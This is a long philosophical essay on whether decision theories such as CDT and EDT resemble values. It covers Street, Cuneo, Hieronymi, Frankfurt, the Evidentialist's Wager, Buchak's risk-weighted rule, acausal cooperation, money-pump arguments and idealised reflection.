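Garfinkel thinks the most serious objection to realism comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. She argues that natural selection shaped our sense of what we should do by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, regardless of whether it was correct. If there are independent facts about what we should do, our intuitions would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. The argument applies to decision theory as well as morality. An instinct to defy blackmailers could have spread because it deterred them, whether or not defying them is rational.

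Street's own view, constructivism, is that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own evaluative attitudes, given the facts. People can be wrong about their reasons because they may not see what their attitudes imply, but the attitudes themselves don't have to meet any further standard. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would have reason to do it. Applied to decision theory, her view would allow an anti-realist to tell a causal decision theorist that CDT is incorrect given his own attitudes. But CDT might be correct for Chloe and EDT for Erica, if their deepest attitudes to choice differed in the right way.

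### Companions in guilt

If we reject facts about what to do, we may also have to reject facts about what to believe. In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo argues:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what we have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends moral facts by showing that more widely accepted facts face the same objections. People find moral facts suspicious because these facts seem to bind everyone, regardless of what anyone wants, and because we can't detect them as we detect tables or magnetic fields. Cuneo thinks the same is true of epistemic facts. Garfinkel says that nearly all the standard objections to moral realism apply to realism about norms in general.

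The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone who denies it can't consistently say we have reason to believe the denial. Parfit thought this might not refute the sceptic, since an argument could succeed even if it undermined itself.

Cuneo's argument is about the norms for belief, not what the beliefs are about. Gravity would exist even if nobody had any reason to believe in it. But suppose someone thinks there is no correct decision theory because facts about what we should do are too strange. If Cuneo is right, they must also deny, for the same reason, that principles such as Occam's razor are correct.

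In *Moral and Epistemic Open-Question Arguments* (2009), Chris Heathwood challenges the first premise. Even if we know that an act would produce the most pleasure, it still makes sense to ask whether the act is right. But if we know that our evidence makes rain very likely, it is much less clear what we could mean by asking whether we have any evidential reason to believe it will rain. Heathwood suggests that facts about reasons for belief may just be facts about what the evidence makes likely, which are not suspicious. We could then reject moral facts without rejecting epistemic ones.

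By Heathwood's test, decision theory seems to belong with morality. Chloe knows that taking one box has the highest expected utility according to EDT, but she can still sensibly ask whether she should do it. Erica can ask the same about taking both boxes, which has the highest expected utility according to CDT. This supports the claimant in the LessWrong exchange, who grouped decision theory with values. But Heathwood's reply also assumes that there is a fact about how likely the evidence makes something. People who think that several priors are equally rational may doubt that there always is one. If they are right, the contrast between beliefs and decision theory is less sharp than his reply requires.

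A decision theory that is like a value is arbitrary only if values are arbitrary. If Cuneo is right, some values are correct, and a decision theory could be correct in the same way. Even on Street's view, a person's values can be mistaken by that person's own standards. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who don't assume realism, point out that in ethics we can reflect on which principles we find most compelling, rather than just saying that we happen to care only about our neighbours. They think we can do the same in decision theory.

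### Reasons behind verdicts

One way to reflect is to start from cases. Many people feel sure that they should cooperate with an exact twin, and treat any theory that implies otherwise as mistaken. DiGiovanni (2026) argues against this in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He imagines a friend at a casino who couldn't work out the odds of an unfamiliar dice game but felt strongly that he should play, and so decided that the outcomes in which he wins must be more probable. DiGiovanni thinks people make the same mistake when they choose a decision theory because it gives the answers they want.

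His argument depends on what it means to say that we should do something. He thinks it means we have decisive reasons to do it, where a reason is something about the situation that makes the act worth choosing. If so, a feeling that we should cooperate can't be one of the reasons. It can help us find them, but then we have to ask whether they are convincing in their own right.

DiGiovanni tries this on two of his own intuitions. He feels that he should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, apparently because the point of a choice isn't to get good news. He also feels that he should cooperate with his twin, apparently because the twin is guaranteed to do whatever he does. But that sounds like choosing in order to get good news, so he can't simply accept both reasons. In functional decision theory, each agent avoids the conflict by thinking of itself as an algorithm running in both rooms. DiGiovanni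 is wary of this, because he seems to be just a human, and wanting to cooperate isn't evidence that he is an algorithm.

He prefers arguments like one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suggests that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it may be no stranger to think we make a difference to the past than to think we make a difference to the future. This would give even someone with no intuitions about particular cases a reason to take EDT seriously.

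DiGiovanni also rejects one common understanding of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. That understanding allows us to give up a judgement about a case, but still counts the judgement as support for a principle. *VDT*, a satirical post on LessWrong, shows how odd it would be to rely on such judgements alone. It proposes to solve decision theory by asking the AI model Claude what to do. A commenter remarked that this theory is well-defined, fits our intuitions better than the serious theories do, and differs from them mainly in being less simple.

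A defender of reflective equilibrium could say that a strong intuition about a case may be a response to good reasons we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that we have little evidence of this. People often find the obvious reasons behind an intuition soon after noticing it, but they seldom learn whether an intuition they couldn't explain for years was right. He says he would change his mind if studies showed that someone's unexplained intuitions had a good record of leading to good reasons.

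He doesn't ask for the same evidence when the intuitions are about reasons, because he thinks those intuitions express what we find compelling and don't predict anything. A realist will find this hard to accept. If there are facts about which reasons are good, we could find bad reasons compelling, and Street's argument from natural selection applies to these intuitions too.

One commenter also objected that reflective equilibrium seems to imply anti-realism, because people with different intuitions will end up with different theories. But people also differ over which reasons they find compelling. Chloe and Erica could both reflect for as long as DiGiovanni wants, and Chloe could still think that a choice shouldn't be a way of getting good news while Erica sees nothing wrong with choosing that way.

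## Whether principles and values are chosen

If Chloe and Erica still disagree after reflection, one of them might hope to end the disagreement by deciding to find the other's reasons compelling. She could do so only if agents could choose their decision theory. There is a good case that we hardly choose even our values, and the critic in the LessWrong exchange thought it only partly true that we choose them. The contrast between values, which seem to be up to us, and principles such as CDT or Occam's razor, which seem to bind us whether we like them or not, may therefore be weaker than it looks.

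### Believing for a bribe

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can acquire a belief just by deciding to. We can't blush at will either, but we can easily imagine people who could. Williams thought believing at will was impossible in a deeper way, because beliefs aim at truth. If someone could give herself a belief at will, she could do it whether or not the belief was true. Knowing this, she couldn't regard what she had acquired as a belief.

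Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, accepts Williams's conclusion but not his argument. She uses Jonathan Bennett's counterexample of an imaginary community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something useful for which they already have some evidence. They then forget that they did so and regard the belief as true, like any other. According to *Deciding to Believe Redux*, philosophers widely regard Williams's argument as a failure, though he may have had a real insight.

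Hieronymi's own explanation depends on which question a reason bears on. A butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty, and anyone convinced by such evidence thereby believes that he is. Now suppose a witness is a terrible liar and will die unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent. Believing him innocent would save her life, but this bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. If it convinces her, she comes to believe that it would be good to believe him innocent, not that he is innocent. Hieronymi calls evidence a "constitutive" reason for a belief and the threat an "extrinsic" one. Other philosophers call threats and bribes reasons of the wrong kind.

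Her distinction also applies to decision theories. Suppose a rich eccentric offers Chloe $1 million to accept EDT by midnight. Chloe sees that accepting EDT would be a good thing. But she and Erica disagree about whether to judge an option by what it is evidence for, and the money has no bearing on that, so at midnight she will still think that two-boxers are right.

The eccentric could change her behaviour much more easily. If he offered her $2,000 to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she would do so and still be following CDT, since taking one box would now leave her $1,000 better off whatever the opaque box contained.

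Someone who denies that there is a correct decision theory might say that accepting one is more like an intention to choose in a certain way, and isn't a belief. That wouldn't make it voluntary. Hieronymi argues that we can't intend at will, just as we can't believe at will. A person might be convinced that an intention to retaliate would deter an attack, but see no reason to retaliate if the attack came anyway. She can't form the intention just because it would be useful, though she could give herself a reason to retaliate by rigging her bombs to explode at home unless she launched them. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same trouble intending to pay the driver.

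Hieronymi accepts that we have a good deal of control over our beliefs. We exercise what she calls evaluative control when we change our minds by reconsidering a question, and managerial control when we act on our minds roughly as we would act on a coffee cup. For example, someone who can't sleep for worrying whether her friends got home can phone them. To earn her million, Chloe could spend a year reading only defenders of EDT, or take a pill that made her believe it, if one existed.

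A CDT agent that rewrites itself to one-box against a future predictor also exercises managerial control. Its reason for the change is the million dollars that one-boxers will get, which resembles the eccentric's bribe. It can make the change without finding one-boxing any more rational than before.

### What people cannot help caring about

A father offered $1 million to stop loving his daughter could not do it, even if he wanted the money for her sake. This suggests that we don't choose our values freely, because if we did, he could stop loving her in exchange for the money.

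The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such limits central to his account of caring. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discussed the words attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In Frankfurt's view, Luther had the strength to act otherwise but couldn't bring himself to do it, and didn't want to be able to. Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity". In another example, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't. She hasn't reconsidered the arguments, but she discovers that she cares about keeping the child more than she had realized while deliberating.

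People do shape their values, however. They take courses in opera or enter monasteries, hoping to care about things they don't yet care about. This is mostly managerial control, since a student can expose herself to opera in ways that might lead her to love it, but can't simply decide to love it. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when a person's reasons don't settle which of two careers to pursue, she can give herself a new reason to pursue one by committing to it. If Chang is right, some of what we value is up to us in a stronger sense, but only where our other reasons leave the matter open.

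Someone evenly torn between CDT and EDT might be able to commit herself to one of them in the same way. So it's wrong to say that we choose our values but not our principles. We can influence both indirectly, and perhaps commit ourselves when our reasons don't settle the matter, but we can't adopt either just because someone pays us to.

Decision theories and values still differ in how much they depend on argument. If Chloe accepts CDT, others can reasonably ask her why, and she might give it up if she had no answer. Frankfurt denied that love has to rest on such reasons. A father who can't say what makes his daughter more deserving of love than other children has no cause to love her less. In this respect, accepting a decision theory is more like holding a belief. But not all values are like the father's love, since people sometimes give up a moral view because of an argument.

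### Choosing for a machine

An engineer who chooses a decision theory for a machine doesn't face these limits. She can build in EDT because her employer wants it or because it is easier to program, even if she doesn't find it convincing. Her choice isn't confused, because deciding how to build the machine doesn't commit her to believing that EDT is correct.

But the engineer can choose the machine's goals for the same sorts of reasons, so she can choose both its principles and its values. An agent reflecting on its own principles and values can't adopt new ones just because someone offers it a bribe. Neither case gives us values that are chosen and principles that aren't. An AI that could rewrite itself could choose both, as the engineer can, but either of them would still need some way to compare the candidates.

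### A rule for choosing rules

A CDT agent compares decision theories by their effects, and Arbital's alphabetical agent compares them by their names. If an agent tried to choose its method of comparison first, it would need another method for that choice, and so on forever.

Lewis Carroll described a similar regress for logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it won't yet accept that the two sides are equal. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise then points out that Achilles now needs another premise, about what follows from all three, and months later he is still adding premises.

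On the usual reading, following a rule of inference takes more than accepting another premise, because at some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion. Likewise, an agent that refused to use any rule for choosing until it had chosen that rule would never choose anything, so any agent that makes choices must have at least one principle it did not choose.

The regress can also arise for agents that have principles but are unsure of them. Suppose Erica isn't certain of EDT. She could act on whichever theory she thinks most probable, or give each theory some weight. If she isn't sure which to do, she seems to need another rule to decide. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney concludes that some norm must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

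One candidate is the correct decision theory. If that theory is CDT, Erica ought to take both boxes, however good her reasons for doubting it. Tarsney prefers to stop one step later, at the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to do what they think they have most reason to do, allowing for their uncertainty.

Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, gives an example that supports making this allowance. An angel who knows what is good, and is honest about it, brings Heloise a box and says that something very good will happen if she opens it. The box contains either an azzip or a buzzip, and she can't tell which. She is also divided equally between two theories of value. On one, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2, and on the other these numbers are reversed. If she thinks each animal equally likely, opening the box has the same expected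 value on both theories:

½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5

Whichever theory is correct, she would leave the box closed if she simply applied it to her beliefs about the animals. Yet she is certain that opening the box would be good, because the angel has brought an azzip if the first theory is true and a buzzip if the second is. She has to consider the theories and the animals together to see this.

Some defenders of acting on such uncertainty cite Philip Trammell's work on where the regress leads. In one of his examples, an agent has a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and she divides her confidence equally between two rules for valuing it. The neutral rule values a gamble at its average, here 0.5, and the cautious rule values it halfway between the average and the worst outcome, here 0.25. Since she doesn't know which rule is right, she treats these two values as the outcomes of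 a new gamble and applies both rules again.

| Step | Neutral rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and both values approach 1/3. She can therefore value the gamble at 1/3 without becoming certain of either rule.

Trammell proved that the values always converge if the agent considers finitely many rules that satisfy certain conditions. One condition is that when the rules one level down disagree, every rule must give a value strictly between their highest and lowest. A worst-case rule breaks this condition because it always returns the lowest value, and even slight confidence in it can determine the final value. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. If the agent has 99% confidence in the averaging rule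 and 1% in the worst-case rule at every level, the averaging rule's value falls from 0.99 to about 0.98, then 0.97, and continues towards zero.

Trammell said he couldn't fully exclude such rules. He also set aside the dispute between CDT and EDT by assuming that the probability of each state doesn't depend on what the agent does. His result shows that uncertainty about rules need not prevent an agent from choosing, but it doesn't settle how many boxes Erica should take.

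### Giving decision theories probabilities

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, do consider an agent who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct. She assigns each theory a probability, as she might to rival scientific hypotheses. If she weights each theory's assessment of an option by its probability, the option is worth

M(a) = P(EDT) × U_EDT(a) + P(CDT) × U_CDT(a)

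MacAskill and colleagues don't insist on this formula, but they use it for their main calculation. They replace the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw one-boxing, and is otherwise empty. Each dose saves a life. Under EDT the options are worth:

One box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

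Both boxes: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives

One-boxing is 8.8 lives better under EDT, while two-boxing is exactly one life better under CDT. Someone who gives EDT a probability above about 10% should therefore take one box. But suppose she gives it only 1%. The case for one-boxing has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, and the case for two-boxing 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high to make these equal.

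MacAskill and colleagues argue that for an altruist they are higher, because other people will face similar problems and some will reason as she does. Suppose her taking one box raises the probability that each of N such people takes one box by 0.01. Under EDT, each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 lives to the value of her one-boxing. Under CDT they add nothing, because she doesn't affect what they do. The two sides balance when

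0.01 × 8.8 × (1 + 0.01N) = 0.99

which gives N = 1,025. With any more correlated agents than that, she should take one box although she is 99% sure of CDT. By one estimate that the paper cites, Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. If so, it would be enough for about one in ten trillion of those people to face such a problem and be correlated with her to this degree.

The argument requires altruism, since a selfish player gains nothing from cures that strangers receive. But the stakes in the original Newcomb's problem are lopsided even for a selfish player. EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. A selfish player who valued every dollar equally would take one box if she gave EDT a probability of just over 0.1%.

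### Comparing the stakes

These calculations assume that a life counts for the same amount under both theories. Comparing stakes across moral theories is notoriously difficult. If one theory favours pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others and another forbids it, neither provides a unit for measuring how much is at stake according to the other. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, because CDT and EDT differ only in the probabilities they use. The agent's values are the same whichever theory is correct.

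"The Evidentialist's Wager" considers the objection that its argument unfairly favours EDT. Suppose someone is unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare, and sets the scale so that the two theories agree about a world with one person. In a world of a billion people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone would then matter a billion times more on the total view than on the average view. The total view would decide nearly every choice, even for someone who thought it was probably false. A causal decision theorist may feel that the wager lets EDT override CDT in the same way.

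MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case that has lower stakes under EDT. An agent plays for charity, with $10,000 in the transparent box and possibly $20,000 in the opaque one. The predictor is 99% accurate. An evil twin, who is certain to choose as the agent does, plays for half the amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that does exactly as much harm as the charity does good. Under CDT, two-boxing is $10,000 better. Under EDT, one-boxing would be $9,600 better, but the twin's winnings cancel half of that, leaving $4,800.

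The example shows that a shared scale doesn't have to favour EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so a small doubt about CDT would lead an altruist to follow EDT in most choices where the two theories disagree. That isn't absurd in itself, since people insure their houses against a small chance of fire. The altruist's choices would then depend heavily, though, on who the correlated agents are.

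If most of the others who reason as an agent does had values opposed to hers, EDT would favour two-boxing, because she wouldn't want them to get the larger prize. MacAskill and colleagues say it would be a striking coincidence if friendly and hostile agents were exactly balanced. But even without an exact balance, the wager can fail if she has no idea which group is larger, because taking one box is then neither good nor bad news overall. She does have some evidence, since she is herself an example of an agent with her reasoning and values, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is.

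The wager also faces the regress, because someone might be unsure whether to weigh the theories at all or to act on the one she finds most probable. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it can be solved.

### Uncertainty or divided loyalty

People's intuitions about Newcomb's problem seem to vary with the stakes. MacAskill (2014) describes two versions in *Normative Uncertainty*. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque box may contain the means to save a million children. He feels sure he should take one box. In the second, the transparent box contains the means to save a million children, and the opaque box may contain the same plus a stick of gum. He feels sure he should take both. CDT favours two-boxing and EDT one-boxing in both versions, so neither theory fits both intuitions. He thinks people are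 hedging between theories they are unsure of. MacAskill and colleagues mention a study in which people were also more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

Robert Nozick, who had noticed this pattern earlier, concluded instead that causal and evidential reasoning were both legitimate and that each deserved some weight in a decision. On his view the weights are more like those that someone who cares about both knowledge and happiness gives to each, and they aren't probabilities that a theory is correct. MacAskill objects that Nozick can't explain why the weights should have one value rather than another, whereas probabilities come from the agent's evidence and reflection. Nozick could answer that people who care about several things can't usually explain their exact weights either.

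Someone who gives EDT a weight of 10% will usually make the same choices on either view, but MacAskill and colleagues describe a case where the choices could differ. Before choosing how many doses to take, an agent learns that a time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000 in which our descendants prove which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5. If she is uncertain in the way she might be about a scientific question, she should pay to read it, since lives depend on the answer. If her weights only measure how much she cares about each kind of reasoning, she has no such question for the proof to settle.

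## How principles shape preferences

An agent undecided between CDT and EDT still has to rank its options, and the ranking depends on how much weight it gives each theory. The critic in the LessWrong exchange argued that minds also use their principles to fill in a sketchy representation of what they value, so agents that converge on principles should converge somewhat on values too.

Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory even if one wants paperclips and the other wants people to flourish. For the argument to work, principles have to affect what agents care about for its own sake, and not only how they pursue it. Showing this is much harder than showing that principles affect preferences.

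### Attitudes to risk

Suppose someone cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She can have $40 for sure, or toss a fair coin and get $100 if it lands heads. The toss has an expected value of $50, so if she maximises expected utility, she tosses the coin.

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a rule that allows her to take the $40. The agent starts from the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If a gamble has two outcomes and p is the chance of the better one, its value is

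u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. When r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth (½)² × 100 = $25, so she prefers the $40, even though her beliefs about the coin and how much she values money haven't changed.

The usual explanation of such caution is a difference in values. Suppose each extra dollar matters less to an agent than the last, and the utility of a sum is its square root. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of $25. If a gamble pays $x with chance p and otherwise nothing, both this agent and Buchak's value it at p²x dollars. They disagree when the worse outcome also pays something. If we add $100 to both results of the coin toss, the gamble is worth $125 to Buchak's agent and about $146 to the other.

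Buchak's rule allows some preferences that are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility, whatever utility function for money a person has. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many choose the sure $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

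Let getting nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility v. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the sure million in the first choice only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, which requires v < 1.1. She takes the 10% chance of $5 million in the second only if 0.10v > 0.11, which requires v > 1.1, so she cannot make both choices. She can make both if she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and v = 2. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth only 0.0121.

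A defender of expected utility could say that the outcomes aren't just sums of money, because winning nothing hurts more after turning down a sure million. That may be true of some people. But Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, warn against stretching utility to cover every impulse that moves someone to act. Utility would then be "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it would be trivial.

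Two people with the same beliefs and values can prefer different options because they weigh risks differently. This gives the critic only limited support, because Buchak thinks many different weightings are rational. If she is right, agents could agree on the form of her rule but never on r, the function that represents how they weigh risks.

### Compromising with strangers

Agents with the same values can also treat other agents' values very differently if they follow different decision theories. Suppose two agents want different things and live too far apart ever to affect each other, but are certain to reason alike about what to do. Each can spend its resources entirely on its own goals, which is worth 10 to itself, or on a compromise worth 6 to itself and 6 to the other.

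An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other agent's. It values acting selfishly at 10 and compromising at 6 + 6 = 12, so it compromises. If q is the probability that the other agent compromises, a CDT agent values acting selfishly at 10 + 6q and compromising at 6 + 6q, so it acts selfishly whatever q is.

If the agents aren't certain to choose alike, the EDT agent should compromise only if doing so raises by more than 2/3 the probability that the other compromises, which is a strong correlation to expect with an alien. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, argue that large numbers can make up for weak correlations. They describe a million agents, of whom 10,000, including the one deciding, have the same values. She is indifferent to what the rest value. Each agent can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth of benefits spread evenly over what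 all million agents value. Her choice raises by 0.002 the probability that each agent who shares her values makes the same choice, and by 0.001 the probability that each of the others does. The table shows how much each choice adds to what she values.

| Source | Keep $1 | Share $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents with her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
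| Total under EDT | about $21 | about $30 |

A CDT agent counts only the first row and keeps the dollar. An EDT agent's choice also depends on the numbers. If her choice raised the probability for agents with other values by only 0.0005, sharing would be worth about $15, and she should keep the dollar.

The agents don't have to be able to help each other directly. In another of Chi and Aldred's examples, A can take $1 or give B $4 by clapping her hands, B can take $1 or give C $5 by whirring an antenna, and C can take $2 or give A $7 by stamping a wheel. If they all reason alike and all give, each ends up richer than if they all keep the money. But if A thinks of her action only as clapping, and not as giving, she has no reason to expect C to do anything similar. Her preference therefore depends on how she describes her choice, as well as on her values and her decision theory.

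Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed this kind of cooperation in 2017, argued that the cooperating agents should maximise a compromise utility function. A participant in the discussion of *Acausal normalcy* concluded that one compromise morality is best, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. If so, agents with very different goals could rank many actions nearly the same way because they share a decision theory.

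This may be the critic's best argument that shared principles can lead to something like shared values, but the values themselves remain different. An AI that wants only paperclips might help build a utopia because it expects distant utopians to make paperclips. If it learned that there were no distant utopians, it would go back to making paperclips.

The compromise also depends on agents converging in how they reason about decisions, which is disputed, because CDT agents won't take part. Chi and Aldred expect some convergence, either because one way of reasoning is correct or because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. They acknowledge that others disagree. Agents who agreed to compromise would still have to agree on whose values count and how much.

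### An egg and a wedding album

The agents in these examples had complete values before they applied their principles. A mind that represents its values only partially may have no preference between some outcomes, and it might then have to use its principles to form one.

*There are no coherence theorems* illustrates this with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the album's owner prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference when the dollar is added, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function can represent her as maximising expected utility.

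Some philosophers argue that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational because they can lead the agent to lose money for nothing. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but can't compare the album with either. A dealer offers to swap her egg for the album. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer to keep the album, so she may accept again, which leaves her with the egg she started with and a dollar less. If making both trades is irrational, she might be rationally required to decide how much the album is worth to her, and a principle would then have changed her values.

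But she doesn't have to make the second swap. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She has already given up the egg, so she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she can foresee every offer and how she would respond, the policy protects her from every pump of this kind without making her act against a preference.

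Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that once the agent has swapped the egg, it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open to her should guide her choice. On this view, both responses to the second offer are rational, so her mistake must be accepting the first swap, which might lead to a loss and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg. A cautious agent would therefore keep the egg. Gustafsson then designs a series of offers that exploits this caution.

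| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | She keeps the egg |

She works backwards from the last offer, where she might choose either way. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could then leave her with the egg minus $2, and wouldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts offer 1 and loses a dollar, even though she could have kept the egg by refusing every offer.

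The policy also works against this series. Someone who has refused the egg minus $1 won't later accept the egg minus $2, and someone who has refused the album won't accept the album minus $1. She can safely refuse all four offers. The argument for filling the gap therefore also depends on the principle that options she has turned down shouldn't influence her later choices. Agents that honour old commitments, such as son of CDT, already reject a similar principle.

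The policy also partly fills the gap, in a way that depends on the agent's history, so two people who start with the same values and the same policy can end up making opposite choices. For example, two people with the same gap might make opposite swaps, one giving up the egg for the album and the other giving up the album for the egg. Both then lose what they have and must choose between the egg minus a dollar and the album minus a dollar. The first has to take the album because she has already turned down the egg, and the second has to take the egg because he has already turned down the album.

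### Two careers and a coin

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents another argument against gaps, one that doesn't need a dealer. Patricia is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither seems better for her, and another $1,000 in salary wouldn't settle it. Now suppose a coin toss will decide the careers of Patricia and a friend, for whom the two lives are just as hard to compare. We can choose between two lotteries.

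| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia is an artist, her friend a banker | Patricia is a banker, her friend an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists and earn $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

In lottery 1, each of two people has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. Lottery 2 gives them the same chances, but the artist's life is slightly better. Lottery 2 therefore seems better for both people, and so better overall. But if the two careers can't be compared, neither possible result of lottery 2 is better than either possible result of lottery 1, and it is hard to see how a lottery could be better when it can't produce a better result.

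Tarsney and colleagues use this conflict to argue that, for any two lives, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. They assume only that it is better for someone to have a higher chance of a better life, other things being equal. They don't assume that anyone maximises expected utility. Buchak's agents would accept the assumption about chances, so the argument applies to them too.

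Someone who thinks the careers can't be compared has to give up one of the two principles. Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance, the principle that a better lottery needs at least one better possible result. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, under natural assumptions about incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance also conflicts with the independence axiom. It then develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

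DiGiovanni, who wanted choices to rest on reasons rather than on intuitions about cases, objects that the argument criticises a pattern of choices across hypothetical situations without identifying anything wrong with the preferences themselves. It gives no reason to think an artist's life is better than a banker's, or the reverse. He thinks we should base preferences on our values and beliefs, and not adjust them afterwards to produce a tidy pattern. He suspects the same objection would undermine most money-pump arguments.

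Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes a similar point about the common argument that maximizing expected utility gives good results in the long run. A series of choices that is good overall can still contain bad ones, so its success doesn't justify each choice.

DiGiovanni's objection is convincing about the egg and the album, but it is weaker when preferences contradict each other. Carlsmith describes a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays for each swap as she goes round the loop. If she thought about how much this was costing her, she would probably change one of the three preferences, and a principle would then have changed what she wants.

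The principle wouldn't determine which preference she should change, and another traveller with the same loop could sensibly change a different one. Completeness constrains preferences even less. Gustafsson says it doesn't require anyone to have a ready-made opinion on every pair of options, only a method for comparing them when the need arises, just as a calculator works out sums without storing every answer. This fits the critic's picture of a mind that works out its preferences as it goes along. But completeness doesn't determine what a wedding album is worth in the way that arithmetic determines the answer all calculators give.

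### Where reflection leads

The critic could reply that, besides checking their preferences for consistency, agents can gather information, consider arguments and imagine outcomes vividly. Perhaps this would lead them to fill the gaps in similar ways.

Carlsmith long leaned towards the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, but he came to doubt that this view gives definite answers. Some of his examples involve ordinary mistakes. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. If Alfred learned this, he would stop trying to please it, though he would still care about the happiness of real puppies. Cindy wants to raise average welfare, but would try to raise total welfare instead if she understood some odd implications of her view. Cindy's case supports the critic more strongly, because an argument changes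 what she wants for its own sake.

Whether such changes lead anywhere in particular depends on what a mind is like. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an AI whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its code reserved for its goals. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and informed without changing that line. Carlsmith thinks people have no such line, only a jumble of feelings, habits and beliefs. So he accepts something like the critic's view of how minds represent values, at least for humans. But if a person's values are whatever results from reflecting on this jumble, we need to know which kind of reflection to use.

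We might say that people should have all the relevant information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who does, and who needs a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it. This being wants to fill the universe with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith isn't sure whether the being has understood something precious or has become an alien.

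The order in which people learn things might also affect what they want. A novel that turns its readers into egoists might affect someone differently if they read it before certain other books. Information alone doesn't resolve a conflict between two things a person wants as ends in themselves. If ordinary knowledge of the world can't determine what someone should want, complete knowledge may not either.

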